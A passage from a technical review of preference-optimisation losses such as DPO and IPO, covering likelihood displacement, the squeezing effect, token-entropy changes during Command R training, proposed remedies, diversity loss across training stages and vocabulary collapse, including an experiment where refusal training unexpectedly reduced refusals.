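Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases h. An increase of 1 changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. If the probabilities start at 0.3 for "Never", 0.6 for "No" and 0.1 for "Yes", they end at 0.08, 0.41 and 0.51. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1 nat, as intended, but "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. Token entropy rises only slightly, from 1.30 to 1.31 bits.

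Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen when W_w and W_l are similar. Subtracting them cancels much of what they share, and the remainder may point in a direction largely unrelated to the preferred token. In all six rows of the table above, the part of W_w − W_l at right angles to W_w was longer than the part along it. For Gemma-2B's "No" and "Never", the part at right angles had length 3.14 and the part along W_w had length 0.16.

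Training also adjusts the unembedding vectors, which always pushes the preferred token's probability up. That probability falls only when the effect through h outweighs this push. The formula describes one instant of training, after which all the vectors have changed. It can therefore explain why "Yes" gained probability in OLMo-1B, but it could not have predicted the later switch to "no".

### A similarity score for longer responses

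For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. The researchers condensed their theorem into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = s_w · s_l − s_w · s_w

Here s_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and s_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The full theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, which is a rough simplification because about 30 per cent of the measured coefficients were not positive.

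The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, by score and chose five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then used DPO to train three models on each group separately. In all three models, the preferred responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had blamed for displacement, did not predict the falls. Repeating the experiment with IPO on other data gave similar results.

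CHES also depends on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would give a score of 10,000, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000. To select training data, the researchers therefore divided each response's summed embeddings by its number of tokens.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

The most worrying result came from training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. The researchers sampled two answers to each of several hundred such prompts from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They labelled refusals as preferred over other answers and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts.

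One epoch of DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 48 nats in Llama and 59 in Gemma, and much of the lost probability went to answers that complied. IPO at τ = 0.01 reduced the log-probability of the preferred responses more, by 66 nats in Llama and 73 in Gemma.

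Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses stopped the loss of refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores also stopped it, and raised refusal rates by more.

| Change in the preferred responses' log-probability (nats) | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
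| IPO | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| IPO with an SFT term | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| IPO on filtered pairs | −45.9 | −29.2 |

Filtering gave the better result even though the preferred responses still lost probability, probably because it changes the direction in which training pushes the model. Pairs of two refusals tend to have high scores, so filtering removes most of them, and the remaining pairs contrast refusing with complying. Probability that leaves one refusal can then go to other refusals. The SFT term raises the probability of one particular wording, but pairs of near-identical refusals stay in the data and keep pushing the model in directions that have little to do with refusing.

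A weakness of the comparison is that the filtered runs may have made far fewer updates. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5 per cent is about 18, which fits in a single batch of 32. If the filtered runs also lasted one epoch, they made one update, while the full runs made about 12. Less training can't be the whole explanation, though, because training only on pairs of two non-refusals, a minority of the data, still lowered refusal rates.

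Two later papers propose ways to train on similar pairs instead of discarding them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses a method called MixDPO, which scored higher than a version of DPO with an added likelihood term when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats each similar pair as a comparison that carries local information about the training goal, instead of applying a margin loss to it. Both results are consistent with the refusal experiment, where applying an ordinary DPO or IPO loss to such pairs caused the harm.

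### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's account needs no vectors, only the softmax. Lowering a token's log-probability by a gradient step of size η changes the logits as follows:

- rejected token: −η(1 − p_l)
- every other token i: +η p_i

The logits of likely tokens therefore rise more than those of unlikely ones. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing the last one down with a step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The second column of results below shows the outcome, and the last two columns show what happens when a different token is pushed down.

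| Token | Start | Fourth pushed down | First pushed down | Third pushed up, fourth pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Token entropy (bits) | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.38 |

When the fourth token is the target, the first gains 0.10, but the fourth had only 0.01 to give. More than nine tenths of the gain comes from the second and third tokens, which nobody had rejected. For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains only if

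p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_l

The threshold here is 0.53, so only the first token exceeds it and gains probability. If the first token is pushed down instead, the threshold is negative, so all the other tokens gain and entropy rises. Squeezing is thus strongest when the distribution is already concentrated and the rejected token is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is usually the case when people or other models wrote the responses, and that sampling both responses from the current model avoids much of the squeezing.

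Researchers proposed squeezing to explain a puzzling result in their 2024 experiments, where every response they tracked became less probable during DPO, including paraphrases of the preferred one. If squeezing is responsible, the lost probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model, which could also make the model repeat stock phrases.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* found the same pattern in 2026. In its Pythia-410M runs on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while the log-probability of the most likely outputs rose by 5.85 nats. The drop for preferred responses was 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

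The effect also occurs outside training on preference pairs. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), notes that machine unlearning and reinforcement learning also push probabilities down, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already scores low. These responses have a small loss, but DPO's weight often does not fully suppress their gradient.

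### Where the two accounts disagree

*Unintentional Unalignment* argues that squeezing alone can't explain why a preferred token loses probability, because a preference loss also pushes that token up. At a position where the two tokens compete directly, the p_i terms of the two pushes cancel, leaving +η for the preferred token's logit, −η for the rejected one's and no change for the rest. In the last column of the table, the preferred token's probability more than doubles as a result, and entropy rises. The paper proves that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, a preferred token in this setting can never lose probability.

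The objection is correct for a single token, but most of a long response comes after the two texts diverge. After that point, the rejected response's contexts receive only the downward push, so squeezing can sharpen their next-token distributions. The preferred response's contexts receive only the upward push, so any fall in probability there must come through shared parameters. Both can happen in the same run.

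The squeezing account predicts that entropy falls and that the most likely token gains probability, whatever that token means. The geometric account predicts which tokens gain, but allows entropy to rise or fall. In OLMo-1B, "no" with a leading space gained 0.90 in probability by step 25, so its average starting probability was at most 0.10. Choosing the most likely token in the starting distribution would not have identified it.

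The refusal experiment also fits the geometric explanation better than squeezing. Training on the models' own samples, where squeezing should be mild, lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 48 to 59 nats. Training on human-labelled responses from other models, where squeezing should be worse, raised it by 25 to 55 nats. The human-labelled data always paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The learning rate was also five times lower for this data, which could explain a smaller change but hardly a change in the opposite direction.

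The squeezing account is more useful for studying token spread because it makes a definite prediction about entropy, but the geometric account is better for judging whether displacement is dangerous.

### How long each loss keeps pushing

In both accounts, the slope of the loss multiplies the whole effect. The push against a rejected token does not weaken by itself as the token becomes unlikely, because the factor 1 − p_l approaches 1 as the token's probability p_l approaches zero, so only the loss can end the push. Under DPO the push fades but never stops, under a hinge loss it stays constant up to the margin and then stops, and under IPO it shrinks to zero at the target and then reverses.

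The distribution can narrow even when there is a stopping point. The next table continues the four-token example, with only the fourth token pushed down, in very small steps.

| Fall in the rejected token's log-probability (nats) | Most likely token | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.04 |

If a gap of 10 nats came entirely from this one token, the distribution would collapse before the hinge at β = 0.1 or IPO at τ = 0.05 stopped widening the gap. If the same gap were spread evenly over 50 such positions, each would lose only 0.04 bits of entropy. IPO and the hinge therefore preserve entropy when the target is small or the gap is spread over many tokens. The DPO gaps that Xu and colleagues measured, at several hundred nats, are large enough for the distribution to collapse at many positions.

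*Gradient-Gated DPO* compared DPO and IPO directly. In Pythia-410M the changes were as follows, in nats:

| Loss | Gap between the responses | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |

IPO's smaller gap accounts for only part of the difference. For every nat of gap, the preferred responses lost 0.82 nats under DPO and 0.11 under IPO. This is consistent with most of the drop coming late, when the rejected response is already improbable, but each loss was tested at only one strength setting, which isn't enough to establish it. IPO also lowered the rejected responses less than DPO did in the three other models. In Qwen1.5-7B, for example, they fell by 2.16 nats under IPO and 10.45 under DPO.

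### Remedies from 2026

The same paper proposes Gate-DPO, which weakens the push on rejected responses that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. One version computes the gate from the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is close to 1 when this mean is well above 0.10 and close to 0 when it is well below. Another version uses the response's least likely tokens, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

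In Pythia-410M, preferred responses lost 11.90 nats under DPO but gained 1.17 under the version based on the mean, which also reduced the drop in unrelated responses from 27.55 to 1.42 nats. The gap was 8.48 nats, the same as under plain IPO, which lowered both groups. Adding the gate to IPO changed the preferred responses from a loss of 0.95 nats to a gain of 0.96 and reduced the drop in unrelated responses from 7.82 to 1.46 nats. The researchers did not test a hinge loss.

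With DPO, the preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and data set, but this does not necessarily preserve entropy. Once the gate closes, lowering the rejected response's probability further hardly reduces the loss, so training keeps raising the preferred response's probability, much as SFT would. In one combination, the preferred response's log-probability rose by 11.82 nats, enough to sharpen the distribution around that response. The evidence on quality is thin, as language-model judges preferred the gated models' answers 52.0 to 68.7 per cent of the time, on only 30 prompts.

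*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. An f-divergence has the form

Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and the KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. This function has its minimum at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The derivation of DPO gives the same loss if the penalty covers only the responses in the data. In that version of the problem, the optimum reduces every stored response to at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, provided that some unseen response has at least as high a reward. SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)² instead, which has its minimum at t = 1 and so removes this reason for a fall. The paper proves that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

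In the resulting loss, each response has its own strength parameter, β divided by π(y)/π_ref(y). For a response that has lost 2 nats, this parameter is about 7 times β. The gradient also becomes negligible sooner. At β = 0.01, this happens in SquaredPO after the rejected response alone falls by 6 nats, while DPO would need a gap of about 2,400 nats to reach an equally low loss.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

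| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the model it started from. The researchers used β = 0.01, a standard value for DPO, and did not tune it for SquaredPO, so a better setting may exist. They compared SquaredPO with DPO and one other variant, χPO, but not with IPO or a hinge loss.

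*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Downward pushes make errors grow fastest in these directions, and the paper changes the optimiser to dampen that growth. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens and adds a regulariser that mainly corrects tokens with low probability. If a few tokens account for most of the fall, the average change per token is a poor guide to how sharp the distributions at those positions have become.

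## Token entropy measured during training of Command R models

A preference loss can flatten or sharpen a next-token distribution, depending on which tokens it makes less likely and for how long. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tracked the token distributions of Cohere models during training with DPO, IPO and a modified hinge loss. Under DPO and IPO, top-10 entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at about the same step as answer quality. Under the hinge loss, top-10 entropy kept rising while top-10 mass fell.

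### Models, data and the modified hinge loss

The researchers started from two instruction-tuned models, an unreleased one with 7 billion parameters and Command R with 35 billion. They used UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation, and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs covering conversations in several languages, code, safety, tool use and database queries. They tested six settings of each loss. Each run lasted at most one epoch, which on UltraFeedback is about 1,960 updates of 32 pairs, and the researchers checked the model every 50 updates.

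The quality test compared each model's answers to 433 prompts with those of five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A closed reward model, which led a reward-model benchmark at the time, scored both answers in each comparison, and the sigmoid of the difference in scores gave a win probability. (The printed formula subtracts the trained model's score from its competitor's, which would give the competitor's chance of winning, but the discussion of the results only makes sense with the opposite sign.) An average over 433 prompts has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points.

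DPO and IPO had their standard forms, with log-probabilities summed over tokens. The hinge loss was different from both versions described earlier. Let a(y) be the average log-probability per token of response y, and a_ref(y) the same average under the reference model. The loss is then

L = max(0, 1 − a(y_w) + a(y_l)) + α log(1 + exp(1 − a(y_w) + a_ref(y_w)))

The first term is SLiC-HF's ranking term with a margin of 1 nat per token. For two 200-token responses, that is a difference of 200 nats in total log-probability, compared with 1 nat in the original SLiC-HF. The second term replaces SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term and is the only one that uses the reference model. It raises the probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.73α at the start of training, 0.5α once the response's log-probability has risen by 1 nat per token, and nearly α if it has fallen by several nats per token.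 Each of the six hinge settings used a different value of α.

### How entropy and mass moved

Shi and colleagues explain the rise and fall of entropy under DPO and IPO by tracking the tokens of the preferred responses. At first these tokens are among the most likely. Training lowers their probability, bringing it closer to that of the other top ten tokens, so entropy rises. The model then picks other tokens more often, its answers become more varied, and win probability improves. Later the preferred tokens become less likely than the others. One or more of those others become much more likely than the rest, so entropy falls and the model assigns high probability to tokens that people did not prefer.

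Lowering the probability of a single token is enough to produce both phases. The next table starts from the four-token distribution used earlier, but the loss now lowers the probability of the most likely token, again in very small steps.

| Fall in the first token's log-probability (nats) | First token | Second token | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 1.53 |
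| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Entropy peaks when the first two tokens are about equally likely, then falls as the second takes over. The squeezing effect then concentrates the distribution further, because the first token is now unlikely. In this example, the choice of loss matters only through how far it shifts the probabilities. A shift that ends early leaves the distribution flatter than it was at the start, while one that continues makes it much sharper.

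Top-10 entropy depends only on the sizes of the ten probabilities, so a fall in entropy doesn't show which tokens are gaining probability. The explanation for DPO and IPO also depends on the preferred responses losing probability at the same time. They did, so the explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not track which tokens gained probability.

Under the hinge loss, the probabilities of the top ten tokens became more equal, and their total fell. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model's outputs became more random, with more tokens from outside the top ten, and they link this to code-switching, where a model switches languages mid-answer. Pushing down a likely token can also produce this pattern. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.70, nine others share 0.28 and the tail has 0.02. If the first token falls to 0.35 and all the others grow by the same factor, top-10 entropy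 rises from about 1.8 to 2.9 bits, and top-10 mass falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

The decoding settings make it less clear that the probability mass lost from the top ten tokens caused the drop in quality. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a top-p of 0.75, so the sampler kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 75 per cent of the probability. A token outside the top ten could appear only where the top ten held less than 75 per cent. If the top ten held 90 per cent on average, for example, there could still be some such positions, but at most positions the sampler would have removed the tail completely. The flattening within the top ten may have reduced quality more than the lost mass did.

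Some of the rise in entropy may also come from the missing rescaling in the printed formula. If M is the top-10 mass and H the entropy after rescaling, the printed sum equals

M × H − M log₂ M

With H fixed at 1 bit, a fall in M from 0.99 to 0.80 raises this sum from 1.00 to 1.06 bits, although the ten tokens keep the same shares relative to one another. The effect is larger for more concentrated distributions. At H = 0.5 bits, the same fall in M raises the sum from 0.51 to 0.66 bits. If the researchers' code follows the formula, the falling mass in the hinge runs would by itself have pushed the entropy curves upwards. The scale of the curves is also uncertain, because the paper gives a maximum of 1, which would be right for base-10 logarithms but not for base 2. The plotted values could therefore be off by a factor of 3.32.

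The fall in top-10 mass appeared only in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. On the private data, top-10 mass did not decline in either model under any of the three losses. The entropy pattern was more consistent. In the 35-billion-parameter model, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in some DPO and IPO runs, and win probability dropped with it. In the smaller model on the same data, the runs with very low entropy did badly, but their win probability recovered when entropy began to rise again.

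### Likelihood, variety and factual recall

Results from Shi and colleagues contradict the common assumption that a preferred response should keep a high probability and a wide lead over the rejected one. For both model sizes, they plotted win probability against the preferred responses' average log-probability, and a curve with one bend had a typical error about a quarter smaller than a straight line did. The best checkpoints lay in the middle of the log-probability range and did not have the widest leads. Under DPO and IPO, the runs with the widest leads tended to get worse after about 1,000 steps. Answer length does not account for these results, since its correlation with log-probability was weak and statistically insignificant.

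For each loss, runs that gave the preferred responses less probability produced more varied text across prompts, as measured by the count of distinct word sequences (EAD). The researchers attribute the early gains in quality to this variety, but it kept growing after win probability had peaked. Late in DPO and IPO training, each next-token distribution was becoming more concentrated while the outputs as a whole contained more distinct word sequences. Both can happen at once because a model can assign high probability to odd words, and EAD counts nonsensical phrases as variety too.

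Factual recall, by contrast, was better in models that gave preferred responses a higher log-probability. The researchers tested the models on two sets of trivia questions, with 3,610 and 7,993 items, and scored the answers by word-level F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the answer contains. This metric favours short answers. Asked where Dakar is, a model that replied "Senegal" scored 100 per cent, while one that replied with two accurate sentences scored 8.7 per cent, because only one of its 22 counted words matched. To check for this bias, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the answers to one set were correct. The scores rose but the trend remained similar, so brevity does not fully explain it.

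### Adding a likelihood term on the preferred responses

Shi and colleagues also trained with DPO plus an SFT term, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement, using four weights λ at each of three values of β:

L = −log σ(βρ) − λ log π(y_w)

The added term raised the log-probability of preferred responses in some runs. In the others it barely changed log-probability, and win probability and diversity hardly changed either. In the larger model on the private data, runs with similar log-probabilities also had similar quality and diversity curves, whatever the value of λ. The researchers conclude that the term is a way to control log-probability and has no separate benefit. Since the best log-probability lies in the middle of the range, too large a weight can make the model worse. A reversal in the entropy trend still indicated trouble in these runs. IPO with the same term gave similar results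 on UltraFeedback, but top-10 mass did not fall.

The gradients help explain why the effect of λ depends on β. The upward push on the preferred response's log-probability is βσ(−βρ) + λ, while the downward push on the rejected response's is still βσ(−βρ). At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the added term doubles the upward push at the start of training. Once the gap ρ reaches 50 nats, DPO's own push has shrunk to 0.00067 and the added term is 75 times as strong. At β = 1, the same λ increases the initial upward push by only a tenth. The added term therefore matters most late in training, or from the start when β is small.

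Like SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term, it can sharpen the token distribution at some positions and flatten it at others. The curves from the DPO runs average over positions, so they don't show these two effects separately.

### Other differences between the losses

Shi and colleagues briefly suggest that the hinge runs behaved differently because DPO and IPO apply other forms of regularisation, but they ran no experiment to test this. Several other differences could explain the contrast equally well.

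DPO and IPO regularise in very different ways, yet token entropy rose and then fell under both. This suggests that the shape of the loss does not determine the entropy curve. If it did, IPO's curve should resemble the hinge loss's at least as much as DPO's, because IPO and the hinge's ranking term both stop widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses at a set point. Unlike the hinge loss, DPO and IPO both measure this gap against the reference model and sum it over tokens.

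The averaging could matter a great deal for token spread. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, worked out what it does to the optimum. They replaced each response's log-probability with its average per token, solved the KL-regularised problem in that form and then converted the solution back. For every response to a given prompt, the result satisfies

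(1/|y|) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = R(y)/β − c

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is the same for all responses to the prompt. The reward now sets the change per token, whereas in ordinary DPO it sets the change for the whole response. If the right-hand side is 0.05, a 20-token response gains 1 nat and a 200-token response gains 10. In their 2024 experiments with averaged losses, the researchers found a trade-off between the length of the answers and their scores.

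Losses other than the hinge loss can also use averaging. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a length-normalised logistic loss with a small margin and an extra term on the responses' own log-ratios. Shi and colleagues could therefore have averaged in all three losses in the Cohere study, but they did so only in the hinge loss, because it performed better that way.

A margin of 1 nat per token may help explain why entropy kept rising. In the four-token example, a fall of 1 nat in the leading token leaves entropy at about 1.44 bits, past the peak but still above the starting value of 1.20. If the hinge runs spread their change evenly over positions, many distributions could have ended up similarly flattened. The loss does not enforce an even spread, however, so this is only one possible explanation.

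The hinge settings differed only in α, the weight of the lifting term, which acts on every pair, including those beyond the margin. The DPO and IPO settings differed in β and τ respectively, which changed how far apart the two responses should move. The six hinge curves therefore show the effect of a stronger lift at a fixed margin, while the six curves for each of the other losses show the effect of changing the gap. Even the best runs for each loss differ in all these choices, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one.

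Gorbatovski and colleagues say the field in general has the same problem, because researchers usually test these algorithms under different recipes, so nobody can tell which design choice matters. A cleaner experiment would train DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge on the same summed log-ratios, without a lifting term, and record entropy at several values of each strength parameter. Repeating it with averaged log-ratios would show how much of the contrast comes from averaging.

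### Entropy and mass as stopping signals

The Cohere study proposes monitoring top-10 entropy and top-10 mass and stopping training when either starts to fall. Both are easy to compute because they need only the model's next-token probabilities, with no judge or reward model. The obvious alternative, the preference loss on held-out pairs, works poorly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe it as only a loose proxy for the quality of the answers the model writes.

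The evidence for the signals is mostly visual. Shi and colleagues report that the turns in entropy and win probability "often" coincide, but they do not count how often or measure how many steps separate them. They also did not stop any run on the signal and compare the resulting model with one chosen by the loss or by the judge. Because they found the signals in these curves, agreement with most of the same curves is weak confirmation. The runs on the private data are a better test, and they support the entropy signal in the 35-billion-parameter model. However, the recovery in the smaller model is a reason not to stop at the first decline.

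Shi and colleagues mention stopping training once entropy falls below a threshold. If entropy rises before it falls, it reaches a threshold at or below its starting value only after losing all of its earlier gain, by which time quality may have been declining for hundreds of steps. A rule that compares each reading with the highest so far would trigger sooner. With a check every 50 steps, waiting for three lower readings in a row would take 150 steps, or about 8 per cent of an epoch on UltraFeedback, and the developer could then return to the checkpoint saved at the peak. No such rule based on entropy alone would have warned of the decline in quality under the hinge loss, because entropy never reversed direction.

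Average entropy can also fall because the answers have become longer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices a model has at each step, calculated as e raised to the average entropy per token in nats. In most of their tasks, it declined as an answer went on. DPO tends to lengthen answers, which adds more of these late, predictable positions. An average over the model's own answers could therefore fall even if training had not changed the distribution at any given position. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of texts, or only over the first 50 tokens, would reduce this problem.

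A threshold can still be useful when a developer calibrates it for one kind of model. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) set one for the step from SFT to reinforcement learning. The paper measured next-token entropy on 40 programming problems and used a threshold of 0.18 nats (0.26 bits) as the first stage of a two-stage check. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, longer SFT lowered entropy, and the checkpoints that looked best after SFT gave the worst results after reinforcement learning. In another setting, the checkpoints ranked the same before and after reinforcement learning. Low entropy therefore indicated a risk but was not enough to choose a checkpoint.

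Shi and colleagues also propose using the signals to adjust training, for example by changing the weight of the likelihood term or adding a term that keeps entropy and mass from falling, but they tested neither. They add that the right amount of spread depends on the task, citing a request for a random number between 0 and 10. If each of the eleven whole numbers is one token, the ideal distribution has an entropy of 3.46 bits and leaves 9 per cent of its probability outside the top ten. The same distribution would be wrong for a question with one correct answer.

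Barla and colleagues avoid having to choose when to stop training. They train several small DPO adapters on separate parts of the data, correct for each adapter's scale, and then take the lowest probability that any adapter gives each response. A high probability from only one adapter therefore has little effect. The method did better than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but it requires running several models when generating text.

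### Diversity at each stage of training

The Cohere models had already been instruction-tuned when the entropy measurements began. More recent studies compare training stages and show how much of the narrowing in a finished model's token distribution happened before preference training.

Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides the closest match to the Cohere measurements. Liu measured top-10 entropy in three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and Zephyr, which went through one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. Liu rescaled the ten probabilities and averaged the entropy over answers to 200 questions about common misconceptions. Liu also sampled ten answers per question and counted how many groups of differently worded answers they formed. The table below adds the same count for Tulu 3, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT, and Karouzos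 and colleagues' figures for semantic diversity in Olmo 3 at each training stage.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, top-10 entropy (bits) | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.12 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, groups among 10 answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | – |
| Tulu 3 8B, groups among 10 answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | not measured | 9.31 |
| Olmo 3 Think, semantic diversity (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
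| Olmo 3 Instruct, semantic diversity (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

In Zephyr, DPO lowered top-10 entropy by 26 per cent, more than twice the drop from SFT. Zephyr's DPO training used the same preference data as the Cohere study, with a learning rate at least ten times lower. The result fits the later phase of the Cohere curves but does not confirm the earlier one. Liu measured only the finished model, so its entropy may have risen before it fell or fallen from the start.

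Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO, mainly because the number of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group rose from 0 out of 200 to 3 (1.5 per cent) after SFT and 8 (4 per cent) after DPO. But the average number of groups, which uses all the data, fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so SFT and DPO contributed about equally. In Tulu 3 the number of groups recovered after SFT, but it was measured after both DPO and reinforcement learning, so either stage could have caused the recovery.

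OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3, gave less diverse answers after each stage of post-training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how hard each new answer was for a language model to predict, given earlier answers to the same prompt. On two sets of prompts, this measure fell from the base model to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and from DPO to reinforcement learning. All three comparisons were preregistered and statistically significant.

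The two Olmo 3 models show how much the SFT data matter. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and its broader data restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained, but it slightly raised Think's diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, although they solved far fewer problems than Think.

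Yang and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones without separating the stages of post-training. Post-training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and sometimes reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, the branching factor of the base models also dropped quickly. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from a few early tokens that lead into predictable text, and a preference loss that changes only those tokens could lower entropy throughout the answer.

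Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On tasks with checkable solutions, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct ones. When they looked only at correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the drop remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on IFEval.

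## Vocabulary collapse under different ranking losses

The entropy changes in the Cohere runs were gradual, but preference training can also produce a model that repeats one token whatever the prompt. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) traced this collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden state that is nearly the same at every position and in both responses of a pair. A loss based on the difference between two responses barely changes under such a shift, so held-out ranking accuracy can stay high while the model stops producing usable text.

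### Accurate rankings, unusable text

The main loss in the study ranks a list of responses. For two responses, it is DPO's logistic loss without a reference model and with each response's log-probability averaged over its tokens. For longer lists, it compares the best response with all those below it, then the second best with all those below it, and so on.

Li and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ordered by how severe their physical consequences would be. Three passes through the data took 504 steps, which they call the base budget. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model put the best response first 99.5 per cent of the time. When it generated text, 96 per cent of its samples degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of "textt", a fragment that the base model almost never chose. This token received 89 per cent of the probability that training had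 taken from other tokens.

When the training was repeated on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, six collapsed within the base budget and 14 within six times that budget. A run counted as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability or most samples degenerated. Twelve of the 14 settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three lineages that didn't collapse, two were trained for at most three times the base budget, so only Llama-3.2-3B completed the sixfold budget without collapsing.

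Repeating the main Llama-2 runs with two more seeds led to collapse onto the same tokens, but most other settings were run only once. The count of 14 comes from training with one loss on one specialised data set for up to 18 passes, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary DPO fails.

### A shift shared by every position

Token i's logit is W_i · h, where W_i is the token's output vector and h is the final hidden state. Adding the same vector b to every h therefore changes that logit by W_i · b at every position, whatever the prompt. The token with the largest W_i · b always gains the most.

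Li and colleagues call b the common-mode offset and measure it as the average change in h over the positions of rejected responses. In six runs, the average shift for a single response had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with the overall mean. The shifts for preferred and rejected responses had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other.

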